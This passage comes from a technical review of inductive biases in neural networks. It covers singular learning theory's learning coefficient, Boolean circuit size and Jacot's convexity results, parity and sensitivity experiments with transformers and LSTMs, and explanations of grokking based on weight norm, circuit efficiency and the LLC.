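If f₁ is the true function, the best weight is w = 1, the error grows as (1 − w)² nearby, and λ = 1/2. If f₂ is the true function, the best weight is w = 0, the error grows as w¹⁶, and λ = 1/16. The model computes f₂ with a squared error of at most 0.0001 of the squared difference between the functions when w is anywhere from 0 to 0.56. It computes f₁ as accurately only when w is above 0.9987. This model therefore makes the random table (f₂) much easier to learn precisely than the identity (f₁).

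The same is true of internal search. Whether a searching network has a lower λ than a lookup network with the same outputs depends on the architecture and the data, so one would have to calculate or measure λ for both.

Lau and colleagues suggest that their example is contrived. In a neural network, the weights act more like source code than like a dial that mixes two ready-made functions. They think λ might therefore depend less on the choice of model among neural networks than among models in general, but they offer this only as a direction for research.

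Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, distinguished two questions in a reply to *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise at all. He thinks the theory comes close to answering this, because λ can be much smaller than d/2. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. He thinks the theory reduces this to the question of why λ is low for such networks on such data, but does not answer it. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism, but he agreed that a low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly over how much the theory contributes to explaining it.

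Another commenter in the same discussion disagreed with Skalse, arguing that the difference between SGD and sampling matters more than many people realise. The commenter's evidence was that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise the answers even though a general solution is available. Skalse answered that a sampler would also memorise occasionally, so the comparison requires measuring how often each one memorises.

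Another problem is that the theorems describe the limit of unlimited data. Skalse considers this limit uninteresting, because classical statistics already explains why a well-behaved learner generalises there. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* adds that in models with many parameters, the formula's error at realistic amounts of data could be very large. It also points out that the exact formula requires directions in which the loss is exactly flat. For example, the loss w₁² + 0.000001w₂² has λ = 1, because it curves in both directions. But for tolerances well above 0.000001, the second term hardly matters, and the low-loss region shrinks as if λ were 1/2. The true coefficient would take effect only with well over a million examples. An estimate made at a realistic tolerance would be closer to 1/2, which is arguably more useful, although it is not the number in the theorems.

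The requirement that the loss be analytic causes a similar difficulty. ReLU networks violate it because their hidden units have kinks. Smooth functions can approximate a ReLU closely, and Skalse does not think the assumption is a serious problem by itself. But combined with the assumption of unlimited data, it can lead to wrong predictions about where the posterior lies. The theory may predict that nearly all of the posterior concentrates where two valleys cross, because an analytic loss is especially flat there. Without that extra flatness, a random walk through the valleys spends little time near the crossing.

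Skalse would instead study the map from weights to functions directly, as in the earlier experiments with random weights. Those experiments did not show which kind of simplicity matters, but he guesses that fully connected networks favour functions with small Boolean circuits, or something very close to that.

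## Circuit size

A Boolean circuit computes with gates instead of adjustable weights. Each gate returns the AND or OR of two bits or the NOT of one, where each bit is an input to the circuit or the output of an earlier gate. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The circuit size of a function is the size of the smallest circuit that computes it.

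XOR, for example, is (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), which takes four gates and has depth 3. The parity function generalises XOR to n inputs and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. A chain of n − 1 XORs computes it with 4(n − 1) gates, so 20 inputs take 76 gates. The chain has depth 57, but arranging the XORs like a knockout tournament reduces this to 15 without adding gates.

Very few functions have circuits this small. Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, counts at most (3T²)^T circuits with T gates, since each gate has one of three types and takes input from at most two others. There are 2^(2²⁰) functions of 20 bits, so nearly all of them need more than about 33,000 gates. According to *The Hardest Explicit Construction* (2021), the hardest functions of n bits need about 2ⁿ/n gates, which is roughly 52,000 for 20 bits.

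### Circuits, programs and running time

A short program can compute parity for inputs of any length by keeping one bit and flipping it at every 1. A circuit handles only one input length, and unrolling this program into a circuit for a million input bits takes about four million gates. In general, unrolling a loop that repeats a step a million times gives a circuit with a million copies of the step, and there may be no smaller circuit that computes the same function. But a small circuit always gives a short program, because a list of its gates is a short description of what it computes.

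Circuit size is closer to running time, since a computation that takes t steps can be done by a circuit with not many more than t gates. The two differ for lookup solutions, because a computer can fetch one entry from a table of a million stored answers in a few steps, whereas a circuit needs gates for every entry. A penalty on circuit size therefore discourages lookup much more than a penalty on running time does. Circuit depth measures running time on a machine whose gates can all work in parallel.

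Interpretability researchers also use "circuit" to mean a part of a trained network that accounts for some behaviour. The 85 subnetworks that Méloux and colleagues found for XOR are circuits in this sense. Their components are real-valued units, and a smaller circuit for the same task may exist outside the network. Boolean circuit size is a property of the function, so it is the same for a network that searches and one that uses lookup if their outputs match, even if the smallest circuit itself contains a search.

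### Finding the smallest circuit

The minimum circuit size problem is to decide whether a function, given as a full table of its outputs, has a circuit with at most s gates. The problem is in the class NP because a proposed circuit is easy to check. Finding a circuit by trying every one with 20 gates means checking up to 4 × 10⁶¹ of them, and Jacot quotes a 2023 assessment that "no known algorithm significantly improves over brute-force search".

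*Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) describes this as a rare example of an NP problem that nobody has solved efficiently or proved NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP. Jacot reports that its status is still open. *Truth Table Minimization of Computational Models* (2013) gives one reason NP-completeness is hard to prove here, based on a result of Kabanets and Cai. Under reasonable assumptions, a natural kind of NP-completeness proof would also produce explicit functions that need large circuits, and finding such functions is a famous unsolved problem.

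Related problems do have hardness proofs. Ilango, Loff and Oliveira proved in 2020 that minimising circuits with several outputs is NP-hard. Ilango also proved hardness when the table specifies only some of the outputs, which is the version closest to machine learning because training data are incomplete in the same way. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) shows that even approximating the minimum size is hard for circuits without NOT gates, assuming that certain NP problems take exponential time.

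It would therefore be very surprising if gradient descent reliably found the smallest circuit that fits its training data. However, these results concern the worst case. Gradient descent could still favour small circuits on the data people use, or favour them without finding the smallest.

### Why averaging can be cheap

Neural networks output real numbers, so Jacot allows a small error. C(f, ε) is the size of the smallest circuit whose output, read as a binary number, has a root-mean-square error of at most ε. The paper studies functions for which

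C(f, ε) ≤ cε^(−γ).

The exponent γ describes how quickly the circuit has to grow as the error shrinks. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 2^γ, which is 4 for γ = 2 and 16 for γ = 4.

Jacot's main result is that for γ above 2, the set of functions that satisfy such a bound is convex up to a constant. A set is convex if it contains every average of its members. Here an average may need a somewhat larger c, but the factor by which c grows doesn't depend on how many functions are averaged. This is unexpected because the obvious way to average 1,000 functions is to build 1,000 circuits and add their outputs, which makes the combined circuit larger as the number of functions grows.

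Random sampling avoids this. The average of a random sample of about 1/ε² functions is within about ε of the full average, however many functions there are. Computing every sampled function to accuracy ε would still require a large circuit, so Jacot uses multilevel Monte Carlo. It averages very rough circuits over a large sample, then adds a series of finer corrections. Each correction is smaller than the one before, so it needs a smaller sample. The table shows the arithmetic for ε = 1/16, ignoring constants.

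| Accuracy reached | Functions sampled | Total gates if γ = 4 | Total gates if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| 1/2 | 64 | 1,024 | 128 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 1/8 | 4 | 16,384 | 32 |
| 1/16 | 1 | 65,536 | 16 |
| All levels | | 87,296 | 496 |

If γ = 4, most of the gates go into the single most accurate circuit, and averaging any number of functions takes only about a third more gates than computing one. If γ = 1, most of the gates go into the rough samples, and the total is 31 times the number needed for one function. At γ = 2, every level uses the same number of gates. Jacot calls the region γ > 2 "Harder than Monte Carlo", because computing the functions there takes more gates than the sampling.

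Convexity matters for training because every local minimum of a convex problem is also a global minimum. Jacot argues that language models are well inside the convex region. A learner that fits N examples with small circuits has a squared test error of about N^(−2/(2+γ)), and the measured loss of language models falls as N^(−0.095). Jacot estimates γ from this as about 18. Solving 2/(2 + γ) = 0.095 gives 19.05, but both values are far above the convexity threshold of 2.

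The inference is weak for other reasons. Language models are trained with a logarithmic loss, not a squared one. The inference also assumes that these models learn about as efficiently as a learner that looks for small circuits, which is part of what Jacot hopes to establish. If they learn less efficiently, the true γ for language could be much lower.

### Pruning a network into a circuit

Gradient descent cannot work on circuits directly, because a gate can't change gradually from AND to OR. Jacot therefore looks for a quantity that depends smoothly on a network's weights and also controls circuit size. The networks are ResNets, in which each layer adds its output to its input. The simplest version of the quantity is

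R_lin(θ) = Σᵢ |θᵢ| × ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖,

where ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖ is the root-mean-square rate at which the output changes with parameter θᵢ. A large weight that hardly affects the output adds little to the sum. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes the weight norm but not R_lin.

An argument from random pruning connects this sum to circuit size:

1. *Randomise the weights.* Multiply each θᵢ by Pᵢ/λᵢ, where Pᵢ is a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean λᵢ. The average weight stays the same, but when λᵢ is small the result is usually zero.
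2. *Estimate the damage.* To first order, the expected squared change in the output is the sum of θᵢ²‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖²/λᵢ.
3. *Count the survivors.* The expected number of nonzero weights is at most the sum of the λᵢ.
4. *Choose the λᵢ.* Making each λᵢ proportional to |θᵢ| × ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖ gives an error of ε with at most R_lin²/ε² surviving weights.

The formula for the number of surviving weights does not include the size of the original network. Suppose a network averages a million inputs, each 1 or −1, using a million weights of one millionth each. Then R_lin = 1, and an error of 0.1 requires only about 100 surviving weights. Pruning here amounts to averaging a sample of 100 inputs instead of all million. A circuit can then carry out the pruned network's arithmetic, and its size exceeds the number of surviving weights only by logarithmic factors.

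The first-order estimate, R_lin, can fail. In the difference network for XOR, the hidden unit max(0, a − b) has a weight of −1 on b. Under the usual convention that a ReLU has zero slope at zero, this weight has no effect on the slope of the output at any of the four inputs, so according to R_lin, removing it should not change the output. But removing it makes the network output 1 rather than 0 when both inputs are 1. Jacot's proof instead uses R(θ), a larger and more complicated quantity based on each unit's largest activity and the most that later layers can magnify a change.

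### The two-sided bound

Jacot proves a bound in each direction. If ResNets with small R(θ) can approximate a function, pruning those networks gives small circuits for it. Conversely, ResNets with small R(θ) can approximate any function that has small circuits and is sufficiently continuous, because a network can imitate the gates using minimum, maximum and negation.

The two bounds don't quite match, because translating a circuit into a ResNet and back can square the number of gates, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Finding the network with the lowest R(θ) therefore guarantees only a circuit whose gate count is at most about the square of the minimum. If the smallest circuit for a function has 1,000 gates, the resulting one could have a million. Every function of 20 bits has a circuit of roughly 52,000 gates, so a guarantee of this form would be useless for such a function if its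 smallest circuit had more than about 230 gates.

The gap may be much smaller for well-behaved functions. When a function is a chain of smooth steps, each with d inputs and k derivatives, the best possible γ is the largest d/k among the steps, and Jacot's method guarantees (d + 3)/k. With d = 10 and k = 2, these are 5 and 6.5, whereas squaring would give 10. Jacot suspects that the full gap arises only when the intermediate steps of the best circuits are highly irregular.

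The continuity condition may be more fundamental. A tiny circuit can compute a step function by comparing the input with a threshold, but a network needs an ever larger R(θ) to make the jump sharper. R(θ) therefore measures a mixture of circuit size and smoothness.

### Does gradient descent minimise it?

These theorems concern what would happen if training minimised R(θ). Nobody has proved that gradient descent does so, and Jacot calls the paper a first step towards showing that networks implicitly minimise circuit size.

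Ordinary training includes no such penalty, and weight decay can favour something else even in a ResNet. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) computes the smallest-norm weights for deep linear ResNets and finds a preference that lies between minimising nuclear norm and minimising rank. For nonlinear ResNets, this suggests a preference for low bottleneck rank, the smallest number of intermediate values through which the whole computation can pass. Any function of a single number has a bottleneck rank of at most 1, however large a circuit it needs.

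Convexity also holds only for functions, not for the weights that gradient descent adjusts. Jacot reports preliminary, unpublished signs that barriers between solutions disappear in very large networks. The remaining difficulty would be escaping saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. Each escape appears to correspond roughly to learning a new sub-circuit.

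Jacot rewrites the search for the smallest circuit as the convex problem of choosing a weighted sum of elementary circuits. This search can still take more than polynomial time, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their size. Convexity helps when the target is a sum of small circuits, because a learner can then find each one separately. Learning a chain of small circuits might also be possible, but Jacot says this seems to require intermediate steps that correlate with the final output.

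In at least one theoretical limit, network training has no general preference for small circuits. The forum post *generalization and infinite width* considers infinitely wide networks under the standard scaling of weights, where training is equivalent to linear regression on features that don't depend on the labels. If the labels come from a deep Boolean circuit, such a network may need exponentially many examples, because it cannot build up the intermediate steps. Under mean-field scaling, networks can develop structure layer by layer.

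### Parity as a test case

Parity separates circuit size from another measure of functions, called sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped on their own. Average sensitivity is the mean of this over all inputs. For 25 inputs, the two measures rank functions very differently:

| Function of 25 bits | Average sensitivity | Gates |
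|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | about 4 | a few hundred |
| Typical random function | about 12.5 | about a million |
| Parity | 25 | 96 |

Parity is twice as sensitive as a typical random function, but its circuit is about 10,000 times smaller. Parity should therefore be easy to learn if training penalises circuit size, but the hardest function to learn if training penalises sensitivity.

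*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks from the counting experiments, first using random weights. About one in 30,000 of 10 million small LSTMs with weights between −10 and 10 computed the parity of five bits, compared with a chance of one in four billion for a function chosen uniformly at random. None of 10 million transformers computed it. On longer inputs too, random transformers mostly had very low sensitivity, while random LSTMs had higher sensitivity.

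They then trained both kinds of network to zero error on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Sensitivity rose in both during training, but it consistently ended lower in the transformers than in the LSTMs. This comparison shows only that transformers favour low sensitivity more strongly than LSTMs do.

The learning experiment used 30,000 examples of 40 bits, labelled with the parity of either all 40 bits or four particular bits. Computing the four-bit parity takes 12 gates, compared with 156 for all 40 bits.

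| Task | Gates | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 4 bits out of 40 | 12 | Generalises well | Fits the training data, near chance on new data |
| Parity of all 40 bits | 156 | Struggles to fit or generalise | Generalises well |

The transformer results are consistent with a preference for either small circuits or low sensitivity. The transformers learned the four-bit task from as few as 2,500 examples, and with the full training set they learned it even when 5% to 20% of the labels were wrong. But the LSTMs learned the function with the larger circuit and failed on the one with the smaller circuit.

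The LSTM result on four-bit parity is strong evidence against a general preference for small circuits. By Jacot's count, there are fewer than 2^22,000 circuits with up to 1,000 gates. A circuit that is right only half the time on new inputs has about a 2^−30,000 chance of matching all 30,000 training labels, so almost certainly no circuit of that size does both. The LSTMs did both, so they almost certainly learned functions that need more than 1,000 gates, even though a 12-gate circuit fitted the same data.

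Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that each architecture suits different functions. A machine that reads one bit at a time needs only two states to track full parity, but more to track parity at four particular positions, because it also has to track its place in the string. They say they don't know exactly why the LSTMs overfit. For strings of up to 20 bits, both kinds of network learned both kinds of parity, so the difference also depends on length.

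Two results did not fit the pattern. On sequences of varying length, transformers and LSTMs did about equally well on tasks similar to four-bit parity. On two film review datasets, trained transformers were no less sensitive than LSTMs. The preference for low sensitivity may therefore matter less for natural language than for strings of random bits.

### Why transformers find parity hard

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) constructs a four-layer transformer that computes parity with weights chosen by hand. It also proves that one layer is not enough for long inputs, because a one-layer transformer's average sensitivity can grow only slightly faster than √n. The difficulty for deeper transformers is therefore in learning parity.

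*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces this difficulty to the shape of the loss. Attention averages over positions, so in a long input, one bit usually changes the average by only about 1/n. To reverse its answer when that bit flips, the transformer has to magnify the difference. It can do this with large weights or with layer normalisation, which divides a layer's activity by its spread and so magnifies it when the spread is small. Hahn and Rofin prove that for a transformer with fixed weights to compute parity, the mean square of this magnification must grow at least in proportion to √(n/log n).

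Large magnification makes the solution fragile. Suppose a transformer outputs 1 or −1, and we add a tiny random change to all its weights. For long inputs, the expected squared change in its output is at least about its average sensitivity divided by the input length n, provided that the network is wide enough for its depth. For parity, this bound is close to 1, which is the squared error of an output of 0, halfway between the two answers. For majority or the first bit, the bound goes to zero as inputs get longer.

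Hahn and Rofin tested this on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, training ten transformers for each function and length. Among the transformers that fitted their function, the loss was orders of magnitude steeper around solutions for parity than around solutions for majority or the first bit, and the steepness around parity solutions grew as the inputs got longer. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the steepness rose sharply just as the loss fell to zero.

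They also trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit inputs, with labels from random functions. The transformers learned functions that were less sensitive than the originals, and the effect was stronger with less training data. New transformers trained on all 1,024 inputs had flatter minima when the labels came from these learned functions than when they came from the originals.

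This supports an explanation based on volume, because sensitive functions occupy little of a transformer's parameter space. It does not establish that they have a high local learning coefficient, since steepness alone changes only the constant in the volume law. The theorems also apply in the limit of very long inputs, and they describe the shape of the loss, not the path gradient descent takes. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers* had already shown why that path matters, since trained transformers learned four-bit parity on inputs of length 40. According to *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026), a random transformer almost surely fails to compute even such sparse parities once the input is long enough.

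Sensitivity is also connected to the weight norm. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that parities of more bits require larger weights and sharper curvature. Full parity has a short program and a small circuit, but a transformer would therefore need large weights to compute it, and the solution would sit in a steep part of the loss. For the reason given earlier, the difficulty of learning parity is easier to reconcile with a preference for small weights or large volumes than with one for short programs or small circuits.

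### Learning one gate at a time

Parity becomes much easier when a transformer outputs intermediate results. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each new answer is the XOR of the previous answer and the next input bit, so it depends on only two bits. The loss stayed fairly flat around the solution even for inputs of about 300 bits.

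This is the same chain of XORs as in the parity circuit, with the output of every XOR included in the training data. Without those outputs, the training data gives only the final answer, and knowing an intermediate step doesn't help predict it. Among all strings longer than 20 bits whose first 20 bits have even parity, exactly half have even parity overall. Parity therefore lacks the correlation between intermediate steps and outputs that Jacot thinks is needed to learn a chain of circuits.

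Some networks may still learn the intermediate steps without help. A comment on the forum post *A circuit prior in NN-bayes* describes unpublished experiments that train deep "ladder xor" networks with SGD and Adam. On 16-bit parity, the networks first learned XORs of four and eight bits in the early layers and then combined them. On 8-bit parity, the first layer had already partly learned the full answer.

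## Tests that set the measures against each other during training

Most of the experiments so far followed only one or two measures. Grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become perfect, makes it possible to compare several of them on the same event. A network that groks first fits its training data with a lookup solution. Much later it switches to a general method that also works on new data. Both solutions have near-zero training loss, so the switch shows which one training prefers, and a measure that training penalises should be lower for the general method. (The two losses are not exactly equal, which matters for one explanation below.)

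### What the networks learn

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using AdamW with strong weight decay. The network soon fitted these pairs perfectly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

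Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. Their account matches the Clock algorithm from the opening section:

1. *Turn the numbers into angles.* The first layer represents a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k called frequencies, and treats b in the same way.
2. *Add the angles.* The middle layers multiply these values. Identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y then give the cosine and sine for a + b.
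3. *Score every answer.* For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) and adds up the results for all the frequencies.

The right answer gets a cosine of 1 at every frequency. A single frequency would barely distinguish it from other answers, because at k = 1 the neighbouring answer scores 0.998. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2. Removing these frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing the other 95% slightly improved its performance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute the second step for networks of this kind, but they agree that the networks learn a general method.

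Nanda and colleagues used the frequencies to follow the general method as it developed. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies kept, and again with only those five removed. Both numbers changed steadily well before test accuracy rose. They divide training into three phases: memorisation, formation of the general method, and a cleanup in which weight decay removes the stored answers. Test accuracy jumps only during the cleanup, when the general method already exists. A complexity measure that moves before the jump may therefore just reflect a change already under way.

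### Weight norm

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) tracked the weight norm in the same setup. The norm rose at first and peaked while the network was overfitting. By the time the network generalised, the norm had fallen below its initial value.

To explain the delay, they compared training and test loss at different weight norms, rescaling the weights after every step to keep the norm fixed. Plotted against the norm, the training loss forms an L, high below some critical norm and close to zero above it. The test loss forms a U, with its lowest point near the critical norm. A network with a larger norm can therefore fit the training data and still generalise badly. Since the training loss is almost flat above the critical norm, weight decay is the main influence on the weights there, and it slowly shrinks their norm towards the critical value.

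Weight decay alone takes about log(w₀/w_c)/(ηγ) steps to shrink the weight norm from w₀ to w_c, where η is the learning rate and γ is the decay strength. With η = 0.001, halving the norm takes about 690 steps at γ = 1 and about 6,900 at γ = 0.1. In the experiments on modular addition, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to γ over roughly two orders of magnitude. Holding the norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value made training and test accuracy rise almost together. Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on MNIST, where it doesn't normally occur, by enlarging the initial weights and using only 1,000 training images.

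Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested whether the critical norm is a threshold. They trained a small network without attention on addition modulo 59. Without intervention, it grokked when its norm had fallen to about 55, and this value varied by only 1–2% as the share of pairs used for training went from 30% to 65%. They then repeated the training but, after memorisation, rescaled all the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen level. They did the same with a one-layer attention model without layer normalisation.

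| Norm held at | Median steps to grok, network without attention | Median steps to grok, attention model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 × critical | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 × critical | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 × critical | 13,426 | 73,966 |
| 1.30 × critical | 27,925 | not tested |

Both networks grokked at every norm in the table, so they don't have to reach a threshold norm first, but the delay grew steeply as the norm rose. In the network without attention, raising the held norm by a tenth of the critical value roughly doubled the delay over most of the range. (The last figure is slightly too low because a few runs had not grokked by the limit of 30,000 steps.) If training had stopped after 20,000 steps, a high norm would have seemed to prevent grokking. Changing the norm once without holding it there had little effect because training soon undid the change.

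Truong and colleagues concede that stronger weight decay could explain the faster grokking below the critical norm. It can't explain the delays above that norm, since weight decay only lowers the norm. The results also depend on the architecture. With layer normalisation, the size of most weights no longer determines the size of the outputs. In a transformer that used it, the total norm at grokking varied widely, and only the output layer's norm stayed nearly constant. Most language models use layer normalisation or something similar, so their total weight norm may be a poor indicator of this kind of change.

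The clamped runs also rule out a reduction in total norm as the reason training leads to one solution over another, because the total norm is fixed. Training can still lead to the general method if that method achieves a lower loss at the same norm.

### Output per unit of weight norm

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, base their explanation on that comparison. They call a mechanism efficient if it produces large logits (the scores a network gives each answer before converting them to probabilities) with small weights. Larger logits for the right answers always lower the loss, but weight decay penalises the weights needed to produce them. Training can therefore improve on a memorised solution by shifting weight norm from the stored answers to a more efficient general method. Generalisation is delayed because the general method takes longer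 to learn.

They illustrate this with a model made of two fixed tables. Table G gives the right answer for every example. Table M gives the right answer for training examples and wrong answers for test examples. Training adjusts the strengths g and m of the two tables. On a training example, the right answer gets a logit of g + m, so only the total matters. On a test example, the right answer gets a logit of g and a wrong one gets m, so test accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% when g overtakes m, even if both change gradually.

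Suppose that table M needs twice as much weight norm as table G to produce the same logit, and that logits grow in proportion to the weights. If G needs a squared norm of g² to produce a logit of g, M needs 4m² to produce a logit of m. The smallest squared norm that gives a total logit of 10 is then 80, with g = 8 and m = 2, compared with 100 for G alone and 400 for M alone. In deeper networks, logits grow faster than this. If they grow at least as fast as the square of the weights, the solution with the smallest norm in this model uses G alone.

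The simulation results fit the explanation. When Varma and colleagues made G less efficient than M, G never grew and the test loss stayed high. When they let both tables learn at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss, without grokking.

The relative efficiency of the two solutions should depend on the amount of training data. A general method that already predicts a new example correctly does not have to change when that example joins the training set. A lookup solution has to store it, which takes more weight norm. Varma and colleagues therefore expected memorisation to be more efficient for very small datasets and the general method for large ones, with a critical size in between. They confirmed two surprising consequences:

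- *Ungrokking.* A network that had already grokked went back to memorising when they continued training it on a dataset well below the critical size.
- *Semi-grokking.* Near the critical size, a network improved late in training but only reached a test accuracy of 83%.

Ungrokking is strong evidence that training does not favour the general method just because it is general. Removing examples doesn't change the shortest program or the smallest circuit for addition modulo 113, but training can still make the network lose the general method. This doesn't decide between weight norm and description length, because a lookup table also gets shorter when it has fewer entries. An answer modulo 113 takes 6.8 bits, so storing 3,830 answers takes about 26,000 bits and storing 500 takes about 3,400. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to work out the critical dataset size that each one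 predicts.

### Grokking without weight decay

Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularisation in their setup, but others have found it in other setups. Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict a property of molecules with zero weight decay, starting from weights three times larger than usual, and saw a sharp late drop in test loss. Truong and colleagues cite work by Golechha in which networks grokked on images and film reviews without weight decay while their weight norm rose. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a related pattern in networks trained without regularisation, the slingshot mechanism of Thilak and co-authors. The norm of the last layers repeatedly grows and then levels off, and grokking occurs only at the start of these episodes.

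These results show that grokking does not require a fall in the total norm. They fit better with a preference for output per unit of norm. Lyu and Li showed that, in homogeneous networks, gradient descent on a classification task keeps raising the normalised margin after fitting the data. Because this margin is relative to the weight norm, it measures much the same thing as efficiency. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, earlier work proved that the solution with cosines and sines maximises the margin, and other work connected margin maximisation to grokking. Slow growth in the normalised margin could therefore produce grokking without weight decay.

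The margin argument does not apply to the molecule network, which predicts a number, because its loss does not keep falling as its outputs grow. Liu and colleagues infer that some implicit regularisation is at work but do not identify it. Truong and colleagues also cite experiments by Notsawo and co-authors in which penalties on rank or on the number of nonzero weights led to grokking, often while the weight norm grew. They also cite Minegishi and co-authors, who found that a sparse network generalised sooner than a dense one with the same norm. Penalising measures other than weight norm can therefore also cause grokking, and weight norm alone is not enough to predict when it happens.

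### Compressed size and the local learning coefficient

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured how far a network's weights could be compressed at each stage of training. They first discarded detail that hardly affected the loss, so that their measure would not count meaningless digits, as exact weight codes do. The compressed size rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised, which fits the idea that a lookup solution contains more information than a general method. But training also penalised large weights, and smaller or lower-rank weights can be easier to compress, so the fall in size could be a side effect of training favouring such weights.

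*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* tracks the local learning coefficient (LLC) while a network learns addition modulo 53 from 40% of the pairs. The network has one hidden layer of 1,024 units, each of which squares its weighted sum. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimated LLC peaked before the jump in test accuracy, then fell as test accuracy rose. The average curvature of the loss followed almost the same path during grokking, but afterwards it increased while the LLC kept falling, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

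The timing in these experiments compares as follows:

| Measure | Before test accuracy rises | While test accuracy rises |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm, with weight decay | Peaks and begins to fall | Continues to fall |
| Compressed size | Rises during memorisation | Falls |
| Estimated LLC | Rises to a peak | Falls |
| Average curvature of the loss | Rises to a peak | Falls |

The norm begins to fall before the network generalises. In Truong and colleagues' experiment, for example, it peaked near step 340, and a run with the norm held at the critical value took about 4,000 steps to grok. The fall in compressed size coincides more closely with generalisation. These curves come from different networks and settings, so we can't tell from the table which measure would fall first in a single run.

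The estimated LLC also rose for a while after training accuracy was nearly perfect. This should not have happened if training only moved towards a lower LLC among solutions of equal loss. A falling loss could explain the rise, as in the Pythia models, so the rise and later fall are weak evidence of a preference for lower LLC unless one also tracks the loss precisely.

The paper's exact formulas do not settle the question either. For addition modulo p with K hidden units, the LLC of the general solution is λ = K(3p − 1)/2. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, this equals 80,896, which is only 512 less than half the network's 162,816 parameters because rescaling gives each hidden unit one redundant direction. For the memorising solution, the formulas put λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, or about 2,800 and 27,100. Taken at face value, they give the memorising solution the lower LLC, whereas the paper's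 account of grokking requires the general solution to have the lower one.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the memorising calculation freezes the first layer and counts only variation in the second. The formula for the general solution also assumes that the hidden units are unrelated, which may not be true of a trained network. If many units duplicate one another, K becomes the number of distinct units, and if there are fewer than about 340 of these, the general solution's value would fall below the upper memorising value. The paper describes its formula as only a reference value. The evidence that grokking lowers the LLC therefore comes from the estimated curves.

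The final LLC also increased in proportion to the number of hidden units, although networks of every width learned to generalise. The LLC of a general method therefore depends on the network that implements it, so it is risky to compare the LLCs of two algorithms unless they run in the same architecture.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the free energy predicts how long grokking takes. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. For each of these, Lakkapragada estimated the free energy after memorisation and after generalisation, and compared the change with the logarithm of the time between them. The relationship was weak and its slope was negative. Lakkapragada counts the negative slope as support, but the formula as printed would give a positive slope if its temperature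 constant is positive.

The hypothesis comes from chemistry, where a reaction's rate depends on the energy barrier between two states. The difference in free energy between the states does not give the height of that barrier, and Lakkapragada leaves measuring it to future work. A footnote mentions a counterexample to the usual ordering. On a sine-wave task, a wide network intended to memorise had a lower LLC than a compact model intended to generalise. The two had different architectures, so this does not contradict the theory, but it shows again that a low LLC does not always identify the general solution.

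Some evidence from language models points the other way. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) estimated a separate LLC for each attention head in a two-layer transformer by varying that head's weights and freezing all the others. In the second layer, heads with lower values tended to run simple algorithms such as induction, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever came after it. Heads with higher values had memorised a larger number of common token sequences.

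This comparison of heads within one network is close to the contrast between lookup and a general method. But the heads do different jobs, so it does not show which of two solutions to the same task has the lower LLC. Wang and colleagues caution that they usually estimate the LLC during training, when the weights may not be at a minimum. They are more confident in the order of their estimates than in the values.

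### The toy model of superposition

Grokking involves a fall in the estimated LLC, but other transitions raise it. The toy model of superposition is a tiny network that compresses several features, most of which are zero at any one time, into a few numbers, often two, and then reconstructs them. With two numbers, the weights give each feature an arrow in the plane. The network can store more features than there are dimensions, which is called superposition, but their arrows then interfere somewhat. The arrows often point to the corners of a regular polygon, and the network can move from one polygon to another during training.

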